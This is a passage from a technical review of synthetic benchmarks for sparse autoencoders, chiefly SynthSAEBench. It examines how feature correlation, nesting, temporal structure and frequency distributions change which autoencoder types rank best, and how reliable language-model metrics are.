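| Firing correlation | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Verbs are equally common in code and prose, and so are line starts, so differences in frequency create no dependence between the two features. They are positively correlated in code and negatively correlated in prose, with equal strength, so the correlations cancel when the texts are combined. A matrix fitted to all tokens would therefore have a zero for this pair. A generator using that matrix would produce about half as many verbs at the start of a line as real code has, and ten times as many as real prose has.

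Adding a third feature, "in code", doesn't let a Gaussian model capture how the dependence changes with context. The other two features are independent of each other overall, and each fires equally often in code and in prose. All three pairs are therefore independent, and the model sets all three correlations to zero. In this milder form of the parity problem, the model's rate for all three features firing together is 0.5% of tokens, while the true rate is 0.95%.

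The overall correlation also depends on the mixture of texts. If a share $w$ of the tokens is code, the firing correlation in this example is $0.1 \times (2w - 1)$. It is −0.06 in a corpus that is 80% prose and +0.06 in one that is 80% code, even though neither kind of text has changed.

A generator could use a separate matrix for each kind of text. Here the Gaussian correlation would have to be about 0.24 in code and −0.47 in prose. Their average is −0.12, but the correlation that fits all tokens together is zero, so blending the two matrices won't work. The generator has to pick the kind of text first and then draw the features. With 100 kinds of text and a rank-25 matrix for each, a researcher would have to set about 41 million weights.

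The effect on a sparse autoencoder follows from the earlier formula for hedging. If "begins a line" has a latent and "is a verb" has none, an autoencoder trained only on code would mix +0.1 of "is a verb" into that latent, and one trained only on prose would mix in −0.1. On an even mixture of code and prose, the two contributions cancel, so the latent contains none of "is a verb". But a wider autoencoder might have separate latents for line beginnings in code and in prose, and each could then mix in some of "is a verb". This is a prediction from the formula, and such cases may be rare in practice. The earlier studies of latents in Gemma and GPT-2 counted joint firings over mixed text, so they can't show how many pairs change sign between contexts.

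### One word, two senses

Words with several senses are the most familiar example. The word "bat" always comes with the feature "animal" in an article about wildlife, but almost never in a report on a cricket match. The two features are nested in the first text and exclusive in the second. Over a corpus with both kinds of text, the pair looks loosely nested with many exceptions, even though each kind of text has few exceptions to its own pattern.

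The trees in SynthSAEBench are fixed, so "bat" belongs under "animal" either in every sample or in none. If each sense had its own feature instead, "bat, the animal" would imply "animal" everywhere, and context would only determine which sense's feature fires. Whether dependence changes with context therefore depends partly on what counts as a feature. Language models may well represent senses separately to some degree, since GPT-2 small has different latents for different uses of "how".

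### Persistence from token to token

In a generator without documents, a feature can't persist from one token to the next, and information can't build up over a passage.

Church's counts of recurring words showed persistence in text itself. More recent studies instead measured the activations of language models. These models use attention to copy information from earlier tokens into later activations, so a model can represent the topic of cosmology at the word "the".

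Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long this lasts for single latents in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b. They let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the component of the activation at token $t$ along the direction of latent $j$, and compared its value $\tau$ tokens after the latent fired with its value at the firing:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ fires at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}$$

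An $R_j$ of 1 means the whole increase is still there, and 0 means the component is back at its average. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the continuity between them. $R_j$ fell more slowly in natural documents than in the spliced ones, and the rate varied widely between latents.

They also tried to improve the reconstruction of a token by adding a weighted copy of the latents from an earlier token. This reduced the error when the earlier token came from the same document, but not when it came from spliced text. With that control, the result is fairly good evidence that continuity within documents affects individual latents. But $R_j$ measures a component of the activation, which can stay high after the latent has stopped firing, so it doesn't measure how often latents occur together over time.

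A latent can also keep firing after the text that triggered it has ended. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Some latents kept firing in later passages unrelated to them. A generator fitted to these latents would include a dependence that isn't in the text.

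### *Priors in Time*

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of order. It uses passages from the Pile to test whether activations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same at every position in a text.

One test measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions over which activations spread. At each position, they took the activations from many texts, scaled them to length 1, and averaged the squared dot product over pairs of texts. The reciprocal of this average is the dimension:

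$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}'_t)^2]}$$

The dimension $d$ equals $k$ when activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. The measured dimension rose steadily with position in the text. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text to make a stationary surrogate, whose dimension stayed nearly constant.

Lubana and colleagues conclude from the rising dimension of activations that later ones contain more concepts. The dimension doesn't quite show that, because it is measured across different texts at the same position. If each activation contained exactly one feature, chosen from 100 equally common, orthogonal ones, the dimension would be 100 although L0 would be 1. A rising dimension could therefore mean that more features fire at later tokens, or only that texts differ more from each other there.

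The researchers also measured the similarity between each activation and those shortly before it. At a given distance, this similarity changed with position in the text. The surrogate for this test replaced every value with the average for its distance, so its similarity had to be the same at every position. The result still shows that one fixed rule for how neighboring activations depend on each other would not fit a whole text.

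#### How much the context explains

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. They found that a context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of an activation's variance. In the fitted curves for the two models in the conference version, the share is 55% to 59% after 100 tokens and 71% to 76% after 500.

The projection uses the current activation to pick the best weights for the 500 earlier activations, separately for each token, so it isn't a forecast. Projecting onto more directions also explains more variance by default. Activations in Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 dimensions, so even 500 random directions would explain about 22%. The measured share is far above that, and the researchers also plot a random baseline. Some of the difference may come from repeated words, because the current word has often appeared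 in the last 500 tokens and two uses of a word tend to have similar activations. Earlier tokens clearly contain a lot of information about later activations, but 80% is an upper estimate of how much of their variance one could predict.

The shuffled surrogate also removes less structure than a synthetic generator that draws each sample independently. A shuffled article about cosmology still contains only tokens from that article, while SynthSAEBench does not group its samples into articles.

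### Do autoencoders assume independence?

Lubana and colleagues argue that standard sparse autoencoders are a poor match for such data because their training objective assumes independence over time. The argument uses a Bayesian reading of the objective. Minimizing squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable latents, given the activations and a prior belief about the latents. The prior is proportional to the exponential of minus the penalty. For a text of $T$ tokens, the penalty is a sum over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

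$$P(\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{z}_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{z}_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the latents at token $t$ and $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty. A product of identical factors implies that the latents at different tokens are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end. The researchers extend this to autoencoders that limit the number of active latents directly, by treating the limit as a penalty.

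The derivation is sound for a penalty, but a prior is only a starting assumption, which the data can override. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty can use more latents late in a text if the activations require it. Only the TopK type can't, because it always uses a fixed number of latents. In an appendix, the same reasoning gives the L1 autoencoder a prior under which all latents are independent. If such a prior prevented recovery, these autoencoders would fail on any correlated features, but in the toy experiments they recovered correlated features when given enough latents and a suitable sparsity.

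A standard autoencoder can't use the order of tokens directly, because it computes each token's latents from that token's activation alone and its loss is an average over tokens. Shuffling all the activations of a corpus after the language model has produced them leaves the loss the same for every setting of the weights. Order therefore affects the best solution only through the combinations of features that attention has gathered into single activations. Independent samples can be good enough for testing a standard autoencoder if they reproduce those combinations. They are useless for testing an autoencoder that draws on earlier tokens, because earlier samples contain no information about later ones.

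### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues built an autoencoder of this second type and called it Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that the context can supply and a part that is new:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = D(\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + \mathbf{z}_{n,t})$$

$D$ contains the latent directions. An attention layer uses the current activation to select among earlier activations and computes the predictable code $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$ from them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder as the novel code $\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$. The sparsity requirement and the independent prior apply only to the novel code.

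After training on a billion tokens from Gemma-2-2b, the method explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, almost exactly as much as a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, which the researchers see as in line with the 80% from the projection. But the projection measured variance, and the predictable part alone explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. Much of the predictable part's length is probably an average that many tokens share.

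#### Stories and dialogue

The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with clear breaks between events and label the events. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two tokens from different events. With standard autoencoders and the novel code, similarity between tokens was low in both cases, and tokens tended to group by word.

To test this directly on activations, the researchers split them into a slowly changing part and a fast-changing part. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part. The three standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part.

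For dialogue, they ran the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations through a version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions, although they had trained the autoencoders on the original version. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, only the predictable code separated the user's tokens cleanly from the assistant's. Its path through a conversation was also fairly smooth, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. Some of this smoothness comes from the method and would appear whatever the text was about, because an attention layer averages over earlier tokens and averages change slowly.

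#### Sentences that mislead

In "The old man the boat", readers first take "the old man" as a person and then find that "man" is the verb. In such garden-path sentences, a word's sense depends on context. When the researchers grouped tokens by how similar their codes were, they got the correct structure from the predictable code and the misleading one from standard autoencoders.

They then compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object hardly changed for the predictable code, but changed a lot for the others. Lubana and colleagues interpret this to mean that the code keeps the possible readings until the object shows which is correct. But the unambiguous sentences have no second reading to keep and gave nearly the same result, so the code could equally be insensitive to the ambiguity.

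#### Dependence that exists only in the context

A test with random walks gives the clearest example of context creating dependence. The researchers placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a three-by-three grid and wrote out a 500-step walk between neighboring words. Only the grid determines which words can follow each other, so a matrix fitted to ordinary text could not contain this pattern. Language models learn it from the walk, and earlier work had found the grid in their activations. The predictable code showed the grid clearly, while the novel code and the standard autoencoders showed it only in part.

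For four of the nine words, replacing the code at the last token with another word's code changed the model's next prediction as the grid would suggest. Changing the novel code also had an effect for two of those four, while changes in a standard autoencoder had an effect for none. The success rate is modest, but this is the only test in the study that intervenes on the model.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that a single attention layer can capture only some kinds of dependence, and that the independent prior on the novel code is still an assumption. In Llama, the novel code often dominated during training until they switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At a layer about 81% of the way through that model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that standard autoencoders may suit such late layers.

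### Other temporal autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues use a simpler method, which reserves 20% of the latents for high-level features and adds a training term that makes these latents similar on adjacent tokens and dissimilar across unrelated texts. (It is easy to confuse with the previous method, which the conference version of *Priors in Time* renamed "Temporal SAE".) On Gemma-2-2b, it reconstructed activations almost as well as BatchTopK, explaining 75% of the variance against 76%. The high-level latents were more useful for identifying a question's subject than those of ordinary autoencoders. Replacing the contrast between texts with a plain penalty on change lowered accuracy on Pythia by 7 points for the subject and 10 for identifying the passage.

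Luo and colleagues object that both methods fix in advance which latents should carry context. Their own autoencoder learns one number $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1 for each latent and reconstructs the activation from a running average:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's value at the current token and $h_j^{(t)}$ is the average passed to the decoder. Most latents learned a small $\lambda_j$ and a few learned a large one. On Gemma, $\lambda_j$ was about 0.00001 for a latent for the phrase "all of" and 0.92 for one for cosmology terms. Even at 0.92, the average halves about every eight tokens, so the latent has to keep firing to stay active through a document.

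In a text spliced from four exam subjects, the averages of the slowest 1% of latents were far more similar within a subject than across subjects, with a gap of 0.57. Before averaging, the gap for the same latents was only 0.03. Much of this difference may come from averaging itself, which makes nearby tokens similar regardless of what is averaged.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the other methods on Gemma with about 20 active latents per token:

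| | Variance explained | Entries the decoder reads per token | Variance explained by the 20 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 20 | 72% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 70% | 20 | 68% |
| Lubana and colleagues | 62% | 3,678 | 29% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73% | 560 | 69% |

In this comparison, Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs clearly worse than BatchTopK, whereas Lubana and colleagues found the two equal. It also adds about a billion parameters, while the running averages add 16,000. Its figure in the last column is low partly because the predictable code was never meant to be sparse. The results for Bhalla and colleagues' method didn't fully replicate either. They had found the high-level latents smoother than the others on both models, but in the version retrained for Pythia, these latents were less smooth.

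*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces TempBench, a test for order made up of synthetic and real tasks with structure across tokens. It also introduces an autoencoder that finds features over several positions at once. The autoencoder did best on both synthetic tasks but on only two of the four real ones, so success on synthetic sequences didn't guarantee success on real text.

### What an adjective does to the active latents

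Context can remove features as well as add them, so a yellow shovel may not have all the features of a shovel plus those of yellow things. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding up to five compatible adjectives to the noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" and comparing the latents that fire on the noun before and after. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing. The share rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in deeper layers.

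In their toy model, by contrast, the latents for two features together matched the union of the latents for each one alone, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1 in most cases. The experiment on nouns concerns a model's activations, so it doesn't show that features in text replace each other when a writer adds an adjective.

Absorption could explain the loss if a latent for "yellow shovel" took over from one for "shovel", but Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates. The researchers also doubt that interference between overlapping directions is enough to explain it. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, around 80% of these now had an input close to zero, not a strongly negative one, so the adjective had mostly removed their support rather than suppressed them.

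*Priors in Time* offers another possible reason why sets of active latents are unstable. If activations near some point vary in more dimensions than the autoencoder has active latents, one fixed set of latents can't reconstruct them all, so the autoencoder has to switch between sets, even for nearby activations. The active latents would then change without any change in the underlying features.

Besides changing the meaning, adding an adjective moves the noun to a later position and separates it from "a", so a latent for "noun right after an article" should stop firing. The toy model can't show how much such effects matter, because its features fire independently and its samples have no neighboring tokens.

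## Which structures change the verdict on a method?

A structure changes the verdict on a method if researchers would make a different decision with it in the synthetic data than without it. It might change which type of autoencoder ranks first, reveal or hide a failure, or alter a recommended setting such as L0. A structure doesn't count if it only shifts every score a little and leaves the ranking the same.

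### Five autoencoders on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder on their benchmark, each with 4,096 latents, using 200 million samples for each. Two of the types have not come up earlier in this report. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. A matching pursuit autoencoder picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

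The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. To measure directions, the researchers pair latents with true features one to one and average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, called "feature match" below. These are the results at an L0 of 25, averaged over five training runs:

| Autoencoder | F1 | Feature match | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 78% |
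| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 84% |

Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction but is the worst at detecting features. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the feature directions overlap. With more overlap, matching pursuit explained more variance, but its F1 and feature match fell. They conclude that it fits the interference between features instead of the features. Nobody can compute the first two columns for a language model, so matching pursuit would appear to work well there even when it failed in this way.

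All five types fall well short of logistic regression trained with the correct labels, which detects the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.97.

Nesting changes one recommended setting here. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features fire per sample, so 25 is the natural L0 for an autoencoder of this width. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that lowering L0 to 20 raises BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82, and JumpReLU's by the same amount. They attribute this to absorption, which makes sense because an autoencoder that has absorbed a parent into its child uses one active latent for both features, and the spare latent then fires for a feature that is absent.

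Matryoshka autoencoders absorb less, and their F1 falls slightly at the lower L0, to 0.86. Their feature match drops to 0.75, just below BatchTopK's. The paper attributes this drop to latents that almost never fire. So the ranking by feature match depends on L0 even when the data stay the same.

### Changing the correlations

The researchers then varied the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 at rank 25, keeping L0 at 25. As the scale rose, every type except Matryoshka explained somewhat more variance, F1 fell slightly, and feature match showed no clear trend. Varying the rank from 1 to 100, at a scale of 0.075, had almost no effect. Deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root, didn't change the general pattern either. Matryoshka still had the best latents, and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction.

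Making firing strengths vary much more did produce a reversal. The standard L1 autoencoder then had the best feature match, although every type of autoencoder became worse at detection. The researchers don't know why. This variation changes how strongly features fire, but not how they occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlapping directions and nesting overshadow the effect of correlation. The null result for rank doesn't surprise them, because they think rank changes the pattern of the correlations but not their strength.

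These experiments barely changed the correlations, so they can't show that an unrealistic matrix does no harm.

### How far the sweeps went

By the earlier calculation, the typical Gaussian correlation between two features (its standard deviation over pairs) is $s^2\sqrt{r}$ until the program starts to shrink the matrix. At rank 25, shrinking starts at a scale of about 0.125, because the largest sum of 25 squared normal draws among 16,384 features is about 63, and $63s^2$ reaches the limit of 0.99 at that scale. The researchers doubled the scale beyond that point, but the correlations did not get stronger.

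| Rank | Scale | Typical Gaussian correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.1 (standard) | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.08 (0.31 without the shrinking) |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.056 |

With the same random seed, the matrices at scales of 0.15 and 0.25 would be identical, so the upper half of the sweep over scales repeats one experiment. Rank changes the strength of the correlations by a factor of ten over the range tested, but they are never strong.

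These values are calculated from the published formulas, and nobody has reported measuring them. The released configuration uses the same rank and scale as the paper, but the values also depend on the software building the matrix as the paper describes. Anyone who reruns the sweep can check how the software builds it by computing a few thousand entries of the matrix.

The ceiling applies at other ranks too. By the same formulas, no combination of rank and scale raises the typical correlation of 16,384 features much above 0.08. With 134 million pairs, a few have much stronger correlations, but correlations as strong as those in Decode Research's example for small models stay rare at any rank and scale.

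The range is even narrower for correlations between firings. On average, the features that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents can track each fire on about 0.6% of samples. Two such features with a Gaussian correlation of 0.08 have a lift of about 1.8 and a firing correlation of about 0.005. The weakest correlation in the two-feature experiments on hedging had a magnitude of 0.11, which is more than 20 times larger. The matrix would need an entry of about 0.5 to give two features this rare a firing correlation of 0.1.

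### Why nesting had more effect

The earlier formula for hedging, $P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$, roughly estimates how much of the missing features the matrix and the trees each add to a latent.

An autoencoder that tracks the 4,096 most frequent features misses 12,288 others, about nine of which fire per sample. With the correlation matrix at its standard scale, a typical latent takes on about 0.0004 of each missing feature. If the features' directions are roughly at right angles, these parts add up to a vector of length 0.05 at most, compared with 1 for the latent's own direction. At the ceiling the length is still below 0.1, which would lower the latent's cosine similarity with its feature by less than 0.01.

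In the trees, about 1,700 of the 4,096 tracked features are parents whose four children all lack a latent. Under the benchmark's rules, when such a parent fires, exactly one of its children nearly always fires too, so each child is present about a quarter of the time. The parent's latent therefore includes about a quarter of each child's direction. Together, these four components have a length of almost 0.5, about ten times the length contributed by the correlation matrix, and they lower the latent's cosine similarity with the parent to about 0.9.

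The estimate ignores absorption and most of the interference, and it assumes that the autoencoder tracks exactly the most frequent features. But it supports the researchers' explanation that nesting overshadows correlation. It also shows how much of this effect is due to the settings, which make the trees about as strict as possible and the correlations nearly as weak as they could be without vanishing.

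A more informative experiment would remove the trees, but none of the reported variations does. The version with deeper trees has more nesting, with 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees, compared with 10,880 in the standard version. Every version of the benchmark therefore has plenty of the nested features that Matryoshka autoencoders handle well. Their lead in F1 is 0.15 at an L0 of 25 but only 0.04 at 20. Nobody knows how much of it would remain if few features were nested, or if each child had several parents.

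The Matryoshka autoencoders' lead is probably not an artifact. They also show far less feature absorption on Gemma, and they do well on SAEBench, the usual set of metrics for autoencoders trained on language models, despite poor reconstruction. But the size of the lead depends on the trees, and a researcher needs to know that size to decide whether 50% more training time is worthwhile.

### The lower-bound argument

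Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark as the lower-bound test mentioned earlier, meaning that a type of autoencoder that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. They add that when an autoencoder fails on a language model, people can always blame the model for not representing concepts as directions, but they can't explain a failure on SynthSAEBench that way.

The argument is good for that purpose, and a random matrix hardly weakens it. But it also assumes that the synthetic data are no harder than text in any way that matters. This is plausible for standard autoencoders but false for a method that relies on something the generator leaves out. Temporal Feature Analysis, for example, would gain nothing from earlier samples in SynthSAEBench, however well it works on documents.

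The argument also supports only negative verdicts. It can't establish that one type of autoencoder will beat another on a language model, because a bound on each doesn't determine which is better. For such comparisons, the researchers rely on the benchmark's resemblance to language models, since it reproduces several findings from them, including the high scores of Matryoshka autoencoders and the near tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This resemblance is weaker support than a successful prediction would be, because the researchers already knew all of these findings when they built the benchmark.

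The difference matters once people use the benchmark to design new autoencoders. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, repeatedly modified an autoencoder to improve its performance on SynthSAEBench. Claude found a dictionary-learning paper from 2010 and turned its algorithm into an encoder, which raised performance by a few percentage points. The post warns against adopting every change yet, because nobody had verified that the improvements carry over to language models. An automated search will exploit any regularity in the benchmark that helps the score, including strict trees with four children per parent.

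### Independent features with a long tail

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used simpler data and reached a harsher verdict. They ran the experiment mentioned earlier with 3,200 independent, equally frequent features in 100 dimensions. Only TopK recovered nearly all of the directions, while JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed as badly as BatchTopK.

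They then changed only how often each feature fired. Every feature had previously fired with a probability of 0.625%. Now the probabilities ranged from about three in a million to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Samples still had about 20 active features on average, the same as the L0 of the autoencoders.

| | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
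| Features recovered by the other three | almost none | 7% to 9% |
| Variance explained | about 67% for the other three | about 71% for all four |

Feature frequency is the clearest case in the literature of a statistical property changing the verdict on a method, and it involves no correlation. One would recommend TopK as a nearly complete solution if all features were equally frequent, but it misses more than half of them when their frequencies have a long tail. The other three types improve a little with the long tail, because they then find the most common features.

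It is unclear how far the failure generalizes, because the directions overlap unusually heavily. By a standard calculation, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbor, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. More dimensions might help all four types. The independence of the features is less of a concern, since there is little point in testing a method on dependent features if it can't recover independent ones. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty. That is likely but not certain, because the experiments on Wikipedia showed that co-occurrence can also help a network by making interference informative. Korznikov and colleagues leave open how to add structured covariances "without arbitrary assumptions", which a random matrix fails to do.

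#### A result that didn't carry over

On language models, the same researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parameters kept random. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2b, these versions scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on several standard metrics, both for TopK and for other types. The researchers infer that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup.

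If a metric can hardly tell a trained autoencoder from a partly random one, it also can't show whether TopK recovers more features than its rivals, so the inference is weaker than it sounds. TopK's advantage may have disappeared on Gemma, or it may still exist without the metric detecting it.

#### Two rankings on the same data

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. They measured the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. The order was the same with 100 active latents.

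Matryoshka came last here but first in the benchmark's own tests at an L0 of 25, which used the same trees and the same matrix. TopK came first here but wasn't among the five types in those tests, so the results don't conflict on TopK. Matryoshka's rank probably changed because the number of latents differed. If the average covers all 16,384 features, as in the group's main experiment, an autoencoder with 4,096 perfect latents would score only about 0.36, since the features without a latent have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest one. A score of 0.64 would require many more latents. One ranking therefore probably shows which type copes best with a shortage of latents, and the other shows which type finds the most features when it has enough.

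Differences in width, L0 or the choice of metric can reverse a ranking of methods on the same data, so it makes sense to rule them out before blaming a disputed ranking on unrealistic co-occurrence.

### Judging metrics by synthetic data

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks language-model metrics against SynthSAEBench using 35 autoencoders, with each of the five types at seven values of L0. For each metric, the paper reports the rank correlation between the metric's scores and the true feature match. A correlation of 1 means the metric ranks the autoencoders correctly, and 0 means it's uninformative.

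Sparse probing did reasonably well. For targets that combine several tracked features, its rank correlation was 0.87 when the probe could use 16 latents. Two other metrics did badly. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for one class, such as "nurse", and checks that probes for other professions still work. At its usual setting, its rank correlation was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one built by hand.

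The verdict on spurious correlation removal depends heavily on the generator. In natural text, a profession and a gender occur together in the data that trained the language model and the autoencoder, so the latents may mix the two. In the synthetic version, the two features come from different trees, and only the weak random matrix connects them. The paper even describes the features at the top of the trees as firing independently. The bias exists only in the samples selected for the probe. An autoencoder trained on data where the two features aren't associated is unlikely to mix them, so the test leaves out the training-data correlation the metric is named for.

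The targeted perturbation test depends on the trees instead. Each group of classes consists of four siblings on the lowest level, which never fire together. This imitates fairly well a data set in which every person has one profession. But the tracked siblings on that level have frequency ranks between about 2,700 and 4,096, so the test covers only the rarest third of the features we can expect the autoencoder to track.

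The paper repeated the tests on three altered versions of the benchmark. One halved all firing probabilities, one multiplied them by 1.5, and one made firing strengths more variable, but none changed which features fire together. The rank correlation for spurious correlation removal with 10 latents was 0.65 on the original benchmark and 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90 on the altered versions, in that order. These differences could be mostly noise, because each altered version had only five trained autoencoders, and the rank correlation of five items in random order has a standard deviation of 0.5.

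The case against both metrics also rests on results from Gemma. With 500 latents switched off, both metrics gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they had trained. More realistic co-occurrence in the synthetic data might well change the scores from that test, but it wouldn't explain the Gemma result.

The favorable verdict on sparse probing is more likely to change. Ideally, probe results for features without a latent should be unrelated to the autoencoder's quality. On the standard benchmark, the rank correlation for such features was 0.23. It rose to 0.73 when features fired more often and to 0.67 when firing strengths varied more. According to the paper, frequent firing lets a probe detect a missing feature through latents for related ones. Related features depend on each other far more strongly in text than in any of these versions of the benchmark. A probe could detect "mentions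 a verdict" from latents for judges, lawyers and trials, and the autoencoder would get credit for a latent it doesn't have. This is a prediction, but it would be easy to test because it needs only synthetic data with topics.

### Combinations missing from the training data

In all of these experiments, training and test samples come from the same generator, so features occur together in the test as they did in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses different combinations of features in training and test. Its simplest example has three features, two of which fire at a time. In the training data, feature 2 fires with either feature 1 or feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never fire together. The test data contain only the pair 1 and 3. The task is to tell whether feature 1 fires with a strength above 0.5.

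A probe can do well in training by relying partly on feature 2, which always accompanies feature 1 in the training data, but this shortcut fails in the test. The problem is worse when there are more features than dimensions, because a boundary that is straight in the features can then be curved in the activations. A linear probe's failure to fit that curve may not show up until the probe is tested on a new combination of features.

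The researchers extended this to between 50 and 10,000 features and compared three approaches:

- A linear probe on the activations, which uses labels.
- Sparse autoencoders of several types, followed by the same kind of probe on their latents.
- Sparse coding, in which an iterative algorithm searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each activation.

When sparse coding was given the true directions, it reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contain enough information. When it had to learn the directions itself, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions badly and fell behind the probe. The autoencoders' latents were no better than the raw activations at any size.

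The new combinations seem to explain only part of the autoencoders' failure. The researchers kept an autoencoder's learned directions but replaced its encoder with the iterative algorithm. This hardly helped, because the directions were wrong and better inference can't fix that. More training data didn't help the autoencoders either, whereas sparse coding with 100 features went from a poor match to a nearly perfect one by 1,000 samples. The linear probe is therefore a better example of a method whose verdict depends on co-occurrence, because it looks good on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones.

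The probes that beat every autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, with an F1 of 0.97, were not tested on new combinations of features, and a fixed correlation matrix can't produce any. Testing them on new combinations would require two settings, one for training and one for testing, and the difference between the settings would matter more than how realistic either one is.

The question is open for language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2b, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found an average accuracy of 95.8% for sparse coding with learned directions, 95.6% for probes on raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. But these tasks contain familiar combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds such combinations in natural text.

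### Verdicts by structure

The table shows these results alongside those from the earlier sections. "Matrix" means a matrix of Gaussian correlations with a threshold, fitted to text as well as possible.

| Structure | Conclusion it affects | Evidence | Would a better matrix suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between common features | Whether narrow autoencoders, or those with a low L0, learn mixed directions | Strong on small synthetic data, indirect on language models | Yes |
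| Correlation across thousands of features | Ranking of autoencoder types | Almost none, because the sweeps stayed below about 0.08 | Yes, if it had much stronger entries |
| Nesting | Absorption, the size of Matryoshka's lead, the best L0 for BatchTopK | Strong for absorption, also on Gemma; moderate for the rest | No, it needs a rule or a tree |
| Exclusion between rare features | Hardly any | Calculation only | No, but little depends on it |
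| Exclusion involving a common feature, such as a language | Whether latents contain negative parts of that feature | Prediction only | For one pair, yes; for many languages, no |
| Long-tailed frequencies | Whether TopK recovers most features | Strong, but from one synthetic experiment | No, the frequencies are a separate setting |
| Topics | How a network arranges its features; whether sparse probing rewards missing latents | Good for the arrangement, prediction for probing | Partly; it distorts large groups of rare features |
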